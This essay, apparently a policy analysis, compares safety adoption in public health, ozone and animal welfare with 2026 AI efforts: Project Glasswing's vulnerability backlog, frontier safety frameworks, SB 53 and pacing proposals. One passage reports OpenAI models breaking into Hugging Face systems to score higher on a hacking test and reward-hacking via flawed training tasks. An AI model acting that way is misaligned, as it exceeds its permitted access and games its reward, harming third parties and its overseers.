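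Carmakers then tried making the safe action harder to avoid. Lights and buzzers in 1972 models had no substantial effect because most people found ways around them. In 1974 models, a lock kept the car from starting until front-seat occupants had fastened their belts in the right order. About half of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter of other drivers. The lock annoyed people so much that Congress ended the requirement within the year. Baker and Haddon preferred airbags because they require no cooperation. But they noted that even a perfect device in new cars takes many years to reach most drivers, because people keep their old cars.

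*Prevention of Injury*, from the National Academies, sorts the options into persuading people, requiring them by law to act, and protecting them automatically through design. Childproof packaging is an example of the third. A 1970 law required childproof containers for hazardous products and limited bottles of baby aspirin to 30 pills. The National Academies report that 226 American children under five died of poisoning in 1970 and 55 in 1985. Research and poison control centers also contributed to the decline, but the packaging worked without parents having to become more careful.

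Frieden's *A Framework for Public Health Action* (2010) extends Haddon's distinction into a five-level pyramid. The base is social conditions such as poverty and education. The next level is changes to people's surroundings that make the healthy option the default, followed by protection that people need only once or rarely (such as vaccination), continuing medical care, and finally advice. The lower levels generally reach more people and require less effort from each person.

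Frieden considers a default good if people would have to make a significant effort to avoid its benefit. Fluoride in the public water supply protects teeth whether or not anyone thinks about it, while a country without it has to keep urging people to brush. Measures higher up Frieden's pyramid depend more on individual effort. At least a third of patients don't take their medicine as advised. Clear advice from a doctor doubles the quit rate among smokers who want to stop, but 90 percent of them still fail.

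The pyramid organizes examples, and Frieden didn't measure every kind of intervention on one scale. A bad default could easily do less good than an excellent education program. Frieden also thinks health programs should generally work at several levels at once.

For AI safety, security guidance like the NCSC's belongs at the top of the pyramid, with medical advice. Paying someone to monitor a company's network is like continuing care, replacing an obsolete server is like a vaccination, and automatic updates are a default.

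Suppose a company sells an email service to a million small businesses and offers a setting that blocks AI-written fraud. If 5 percent of customers change the default, whichever it is, the setting protects 50,000 businesses when it is off by default and 950,000 when it is on. The plan requires the same coverage either way, but turning the setting on by default takes a decision by one supplier instead of hundreds of thousands of customers.

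A default works less well if it gets in people's way, as the seat-belt buzzers did. It also lets one supplier's mistake affect many people at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. And a supplier can't protect equipment it no longer supports or never controlled.

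Frieden adds that defaults are more effective than advice but often provoke political opposition, as water fluoridation and limits on artificial trans fats did. Replacing many small decisions with one large one also gives opponents a single decision to block. Advice needs almost no political support, so governments like it even when it does little.

### Ozone: boycotts and a few big producers

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. They called for people to stop buying spray cans that contained CFCs.

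Many Americans stopped buying aerosols that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes boycotts and local bans that gained strength when large brands turned against CFCs. SC Johnson says it removed them from its production lines on June 17, 1975. It and other brands advertised against products that still used CFCs, and almost every American company had switched before the government banned nonessential aerosol uses. *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* (Singer, 2023) dates that ban to March 17, 1978.

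Shoppers made this change quickly, helped by cheaper alternatives, but it didn't solve the problem. Most of Europe kept using CFCs in spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier decline. Avoiding CFCs in foam was harder than switching deodorants, because people couldn't see what had gone into the foam in their walls.

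CFCs had fewer than half a dozen major producers, and DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont resisted regulation for years, and in the early 1980s it stopped paying for research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were available. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported international limits.

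A year later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required CFC production to fall by half. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, reports that on March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. Andersen and colleagues report that countries had phased out 99 percent of the controlled chemicals by 2017.

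DuPont also expected to profit. CFCs had become cheap because too many factories made them. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only large chemical companies could easily make them. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes and bind DuPont's competitors too.

Working through CFC producers still required the industries that used CFCs to redesign their products. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) contrasts these industries, which were too varied to coordinate, with the producers, 13 of which quickly joined programs to test substitutes together. Electronics firms made the change faster than DuPont expected, often by cleaning circuit boards with water or not cleaning them at all.

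Public demand helped get the producers to change, though mostly through politics. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the political impact of the ozone hole, the threat of American regulation and DuPont's pursuit of profit shaped the international rules. The 1970s boycotts also contributed indirectly, by leaving DuPont with excess capacity and a business less worth defending. But nobody had to persuade the owners of hundreds of millions of refrigerators to act.

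### Iodized salt: a pill or a pinch

Too little iodine can cause goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and during pregnancy it can damage the child's brain. In 1917 the doctors David Marine and Oliver Kimball began giving iodine to schoolgirls in Akron, Ohio. Five of the 2,190 girls who took it developed an enlarged thyroid, compared with 495 of the 2,305 who didn't.

The treatment worked extremely well, but somebody had to give each child a course of it twice a year. Doctors in Michigan looked for a food everyone already ate, and persuaded salt producers to add iodine. Iodized salt went on sale there in May 1924, and Morton Salt began selling it nationally that fall. In the Michigan counties where doctors had measured goiter, the share of schoolchildren with it fell from about 39 percent in 1924 to about 9 percent by the end of the decade.

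Iodized salt is one of Frieden's examples of a healthier default. In the United States it was only a partial default, because stores still sold plain salt and Congress never made iodine compulsory. Michigan's doctors had to teach the public to buy iodized salt. Many other countries later required producers to add iodine. UNICEF estimates that less than 20 percent of households in developing countries used iodized salt in 1990, when governments set a goal of reaching everyone, and about 70 percent did by 2000.

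Salt producers needed very little pressure from the public, because iodine costs only a few cents per person per year and doesn't noticeably change the taste of salt. Doctors and officials could persuade them directly. Coverage grew more slowly where thousands of small producers made the salt, because inspecting them all was somewhat like the original problem of reaching every household.

### Cages and diets

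Animal welfare groups have tried both routes to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. One is to ask people to stop eating meat or eggs. Decades of these appeals have produced no visible rise in the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian, which was 6 percent in Gallup's 1999 poll, 5 percent in 2018 and 4 percent in 2023. The polls miss people who merely eat less meat, and the numbers might have been lower without the appeals.

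The other route is to ask companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In September 2015, after years of pressure from campaigners, McDonald's promised to switch to cage-free eggs within ten years at its American and Canadian restaurants, which used about two billion eggs a year. Well over a hundred other companies made similar promises soon afterward. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than 10 percent in 2015 to about 40 percent by 2024. McDonald's finished its American switch that year, ahead of schedule.

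The two routes have slightly different goals. A person who gives up eggs no longer pays for any hen's captivity, while a cage-free hen still lives on a crowded farm. The companies' promises explain only part of the change, because several states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. California voters approved such a law in 2018 with about 63 percent of the vote.

Companies responded to organized campaigners who could damage their reputations, and probably also to voters' evident dislike of cages. Shoppers' demand doesn't seem to have influenced them, since most people were still buying the cheaper eggs. The public had to disapprove of cages enough to make the threats believable, but people didn't have to buy different eggs. Restaurants generally kept their promises better than supermarkets, whose customers could still choose the cheaper eggs.

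## What happened in 2026 when the world's software needed repair within months?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a real test of a plan that needs broad adoption before AI reaches a certain capability. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, to give about 50 partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic withheld the model from the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

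The deadline for repairs was the day somebody else released a similar model. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, only those two did better than GLM-5.3.

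Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held back the model's trained parameters for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls. Defenders therefore had about 20 weeks between the launch of Glasswing and the day anyone could download a model with roughly comparable skills.

### Finding the flaws was the easy part

By May 22, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had found 23,019 suspected flaws that nobody had checked yet.

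Somebody then has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic hired six security firms to do most of this. The report goes privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and they write and release a fix.

Most of the candidates that people checked were real flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 that the model rated as serious, and had confirmed 1,587 as flaws and 1,094 as serious. But the reviewers couldn't keep up with the model. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, or about one in six.

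Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a security mailing list, which allows a comparison with November:

| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
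| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

For serious flaws alone, Anthropic had reported 530 by May, and maintainers had patched 75.

Maintainers patched about 23 reported flaws a week between May and November, while the number waiting for a patch tripled. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear November's backlog. It would probably take less time, because 3,225 of the reports reached maintainers without an independent check, and some of those won't need a fix. But the pace barely changed during the period. Anthropic had counted 421 patches by early September, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

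### A "staggering failure"?

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security vendor, has followed Glasswing since it began. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he says the results look like "a staggering failure". He relies mainly on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2 the ledger listed 217 findings as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000.

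The ledger's figure of 217 fixes is probably much too low. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date, and its count had risen by 208 while the ledger's rose by only 15. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. His own search of CVEs, the entries in the public catalog of known software flaws, found 442 credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes.

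Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. By November, they had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 percent in May.

More than 1,600 ledger entries are marked as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. This means some maintainers received two reports of the same bug. Garrity also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was holding them back, but under this definition they don't show that. He did find 18 other flaws that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

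In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Maintainers were also overloaded.

The first reason no longer applied by November, because any 90-day period open on May 22 had ended by August 20. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of the flaws reported by that date would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Missed patches and invalid reports may account for some of these. Overload is probably the main reason for the rest, since several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

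VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity sees as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the fixes arrived before attackers could use the flaws. Attackers never use most known flaws, so a count of two doesn't show which explanation is right.

Garrity's point about severity is better supported. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. When nearly every finding is rated serious, a maintainer with one free evening a week can't easily tell which to read first.

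Glasswing led to hundreds of repairs, including one in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The wolfSSL flaw would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. But in 20 weeks, Glasswing didn't come close to repairing all the flaws it had found.

### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla, which had access to the same model, fixed 271 flaws in April's Firefox 150 and rated 180 of them as high severity. A month later, the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had together patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

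*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla used AI to find and fix flaws in its browser. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of flaws found with an earlier model. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own search system on top of its existing automated tests. Whenever the AI flagged a possible flaw, it had to write a test that triggered the problem, and the system discarded anything it couldn't reproduce. Staff then removed duplicates, assigned each bug to an engineer and tracked it until the fix shipped. These engineers told the system's builders what was going wrong, so the reports kept improving. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla only had to swap in the new model.

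The work still took more than 100 people to contribute code, and others to handle testing and releases. Mozilla mentions "long days over the last few months". Firefox releases fixed 423 security bugs in April, including some found by other means, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla had the advantage of engineers who knew the code and control over every step from the search to the release. Anthropic saw something similar among companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, on their own code. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

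### Maintainers ran out of time

Most projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla. Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, or about seven each. Even seven could be hard to manage, because a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and others were sending reports too. Z.ai said in August that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) cites a count of 86,430 new CVEs between January and late October, more than twice as many as in the same period of 2025. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects and where Gascón helps handle security reports, had published 146 CVEs by then, compared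 with three in all of 2025.

The OpenJS Foundation paused its security work from September 17 to October 6, after the project behind the data-transfer tool curl took a break it called its "Summer of Bliss". The foundation invited other projects to join, and the Express web framework project did. Someone kept watch for emergencies, but none came. Gascón explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript projects and can't sustain it without rest.

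That break began about three weeks after GLM-5.3 became available to download. It seems to have done no harm, although a planner looking only at the deadline would have wanted everyone working. Losing the volunteers for good would have delayed the work by much more than three weeks.

Other projects became harder to contact. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how curl stopped paying people for reporting flaws and GitHub began letting maintainers restrict who can propose changes. Chiang thinks these limits reduce the flood of poor submissions but don't stop malicious releases from accounts that projects already trust, as happened in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm. Catching those releases takes more reviewers and tighter control over who can publish.

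### More reports or better ones?

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner to get around the shortage of reviewers. The service sends the model's findings straight to projects that ask for them, without a human checking them first. Reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that testers examined 97 supposedly serious findings from an early version of the scans. Anthropic said 85 were good enough to report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said that Anthropic's reports, including raw ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people".

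VulnCheck reports, however, that by early November the curl project had assessed 25 of 34 published findings, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. These results may not be typical, because experts may have searched curl so often that few serious flaws remain. But Anthropic's 94.2 percent accuracy figure also doesn't measure what maintainers care about, because it counts a finding as correct if a security firm confirms that the bug is real, even if the project already knows about it or has no reason to fix it.

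Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, since unchecked reports would only add to an overloaded maintainer's work, but it excludes the projects that most need help. In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (TNW, 2026). The fund provides credits, presumably for using Anthropic's models. Maintainers can use these to have an AI draft patches, but the credits don't pay for the time it takes to review them.

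GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried sending fewer reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes their pilot, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix before contacting anyone, spending about two days on each project.

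By November 15 maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56 percent), compared with 12 percent for Anthropic's reports. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said it normally took 30 minutes to an hour to understand a report before starting on a fix. Microsoft had similar success with the Linux kernel, where maintainers merged 38 fixes after 59 reports (Zhang 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

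The comparison somewhat favors the pilot, because all six projects had come through a GitHub funding program for security and may be better organized than most. Expanding the pilot would also take a lot of researchers' time. If "two days" means two days of one researcher's time per project, the seven researchers would need about nine months to cover the 680 projects that Anthropic contacted. If it means two days of the whole team's time, they would need more than five years. Still, a few dozen people doing this work would probably get more flaws fixed than another 10,000 candidates would.

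### From a published fix to an installed one

Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had reached an official release by mid-November, and a release protects a computer only once it is installed. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean the fix is in wide use. Its count of 629 patches is therefore little evidence of how many computers are safer.

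The programming language PHP shows how much work can remain after a fix is released. PHP runs about 70 percent of websites whose server language is known. On October 21 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a server, but they had no power to install those fixes on other people's machines. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) stresses that hosting companies, software vendors and public institutions had to install them on the machines they run.

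PHP also shows the value of paid maintainers. A 2024 audit funded by the German government had found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. Fixing it safely required difficult choices about compatibility with other people's software, and the PHP Foundation says funded engineers made that work possible.

Sometimes installing an update isn't enough. During the same week, maintainers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, released an update that stopped trusting certificates from a compromised company. Gascón notes that the update didn't protect some servers because they take their list of trusted companies from the operating system. The owners of those servers had to discover this and make another change.

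Publishing a fix can also create a danger. During the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in recent versions of Firefox, though similar attempts against Chrome failed. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which might still be too slow. Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall from such models.

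This changes how much a partly finished repair campaign helps. If a tenth of firms install a published fix, those firms are protected, but publication may have made the other nine-tenths easier to attack. Withholding the fix forever would be worse, because somebody else could find the flaw. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them quickly. The software's maker can do both, but an office with updates turned off would still be exposed.

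### Would other broad-adoption plans go the same way?

AI made finding flaws much faster in 2026, but the slowest step limited the pace of repairs. At first that step was checking the reports, so most candidate flaws never reached a maintainer. Where reports did arrive, the limit was the maintainers' time. If a maintainer can fix two flaws a month, a model that finds 20 a month instead of 10 only lengthens the list, while a second maintainer might double the number of fixes.

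The lesson probably applies to other plans whose early steps AI can speed up, such as better screening systems for DNA orders or better tools for public debate. Anyone proposing such a plan should be able to say who will do each later step and how many hours those people have. Nobody did this well for Glasswing, even though maintainers had been complaining about floods of AI-written reports since 2025.

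Glasswing is much weaker evidence about norms. Almost everyone involved already agreed that software flaws are bad and that somebody should fix them. A maintainer could test whether a repair worked, and each repair was useful even if other projects did nothing. Refusing to build superintelligence has neither advantage, though it also takes no scarce technical skill. We therefore can't infer from the slow repairs whether a norm against building it would spread faster or slower than they did.

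We can learn even less from them about loss of control. The defenders had a model that did what they asked, and its developer could keep it from others while they worked. Neither would be true if a developer lost control of a superhuman system, though more secure software might still give that system fewer ways to break into other computers.

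## Is it easier to work through a few AI developers?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 with a single decision, but the repairs that this decision allowed time for depended on volunteers at hundreds of open-source projects. Developer-focused plans try to rely on decisions like Anthropic's, which need only a few executives to agree. Whatever those executives change in a product reaches everyone who uses it, without anyone having to learn a habit or install an update. For example, if OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, the refusal covers all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

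Developers can also act quickly. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on an internal hacking test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI then added monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and to pause automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a test by AISI, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

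Large populations rarely change that fast. But both companies were reacting to break-ins, and a plan to prevent loss of control can't depend on the first accident being mild.

### From one framework to a dozen

Frontier safety frameworks are the best-documented example of a safety practice spreading among AI developers. A framework is a company's published policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. In most frameworks, the company names a capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards or tighter security once a model has it.

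Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise. By March 2025, 18 months after the first framework, METR counted 12 published frameworks.

Those 12 were 60 percent of the companies that had signed. In the Bass model, a typical product takes about seven and a half years to reach 60 percent of its eventual adopters. The comparison favors the companies, because they had already promised in public and a policy document takes little work to write.

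Voluntary adoption then seems to have leveled off. The *International AI Safety Report* also counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Z.ai, which later made GLM-5.3, had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, but wasn't among the 12 in METR's count. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to have a framework, so the practice is no longer entirely voluntary.

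### Did the companies do what they had published?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that its policy reserved for models able to help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risk for its ChatGPT agent.

Companies were late on other promises. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

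A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if it lacked the necessary protections. Coinlive reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, justified the change to TIME by saying that a one-sided promise to stop is meaningless if competitors keep going.

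Yet Anthropic did pause some training that summer, and on November 30 it said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as security and alignment. Anthropic slowed down even though it had given up the pledge, so its policy was a poor guide to its behavior. A company that pauses without having promised to can also resume training without breaking a promise.

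Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made much the same complaint about the summer pauses, telling Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing because ad hoc decisions weren't enough. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research raise a related problem. A company that judges for itself when a threshold applies can follow its policy sincerely and still act late.

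### How long does a law take?

A law can bind all the large companies on the same day, so none of them loses by being the first to comply. California's SB 53 was the first American state law written for frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

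The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a recognized way to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

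How long these rules took depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Duties took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| The bill that came before SB 53, February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| Drafting of the EU code began, September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
| EU AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |

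Counting from the later starting points makes the process look easier than it was. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the earlier and stricter bill in September 2024, and much of the argument over SB 53 had taken place by then. The EU code could be written quickly because the Act behind it had already passed. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine these developers only from August 2026, more than five years after the original proposal.

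So legislators can't wait for a dangerous capability to appear and then regulate it within an adaptation buffer of four to ten months. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by using what Toner calls a frontier target. It requires companies to assess each new frontier model, whatever its capabilities.

SB 53's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations may undermine this approach. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. Anthropic may still count as a large developer because of another model, but SB 53's duties for individual models could miss some of the most capable ones. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may stay useful longer. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but legislators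 would have to pass them.

SB 53 also leaves each company to decide what its framework promises. Anthropic could legally drop its pledge to pause because the law lets companies weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and give a reason. A fine of $1 million is too small to matter to a company preparing a trillion-dollar share offering. The law's main effect is probably that a company can no longer quietly ignore a policy it has published.

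### Can the companies agree on a pace?

By the autumn of 2026, some leaders of AI companies wanted to go further and slow the whole field down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter, quoted by Willison (2026), that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

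On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as both a reason to build AI and a reason to limit it.

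Such limits need a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity. A language model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. For each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Let pᵢ be the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next at position i. Over N positions,

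loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's loss figures a week earlier, as a first step toward a shared standard.

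Four days after the Altman and Brockman proposal, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

The clearest drawback is that loss ignores what happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as writing code and gets rewarded for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

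| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

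Loss is also easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarizes Kaplan as arguing that a company can change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, which avoids the limit at almost no cost.

As a simplified example, suppose a model chooses between two words, is right 80 percent of the time, and gives its choice a probability of 80 percent. Its loss is 0.50. If its developer adjusts it to claim 99 percent confidence in the same choices, its loss rises to 0.93. The model is still right just as often, but it looks much weaker when judged by its loss. An auditor with access to the model could detect and reverse this adjustment, but might not catch a subtler change made during training.

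Kaplan still worries that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed the summer's incidents partly on flawed reinforcement learning tasks, which can teach a model to get its reward by cheating.

These are strong objections to a limit that uses loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements. Loss may also be better than a count of computing operations, which misses improvements in efficiency. Someone at METR made that point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Anthropic's models trained below 10^26 operations are evidence for it. Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A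 company could try to hold down those numbers as well, so Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

There is still no agreement. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

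Amodei's more specific proposal, from the same day, would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. For a company that produces a new generation every six months, 14 days would add at most 8 percent to each cycle, and 90 days could add almost 50 percent. The real delay would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models in the meantime.

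### Is it legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Each company may decide by itself to slow down, even if others do the same, but an agreement to slow down can be illegal even if the motive is good. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might rule out the coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

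Amodei published the September essay over a weekend, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. By Friday, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

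Filing a suit is easy, but to win, the subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed. The suit may still make company lawyers cautious. Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as one that labs could "individually" adopt, which is also the legally safer description.

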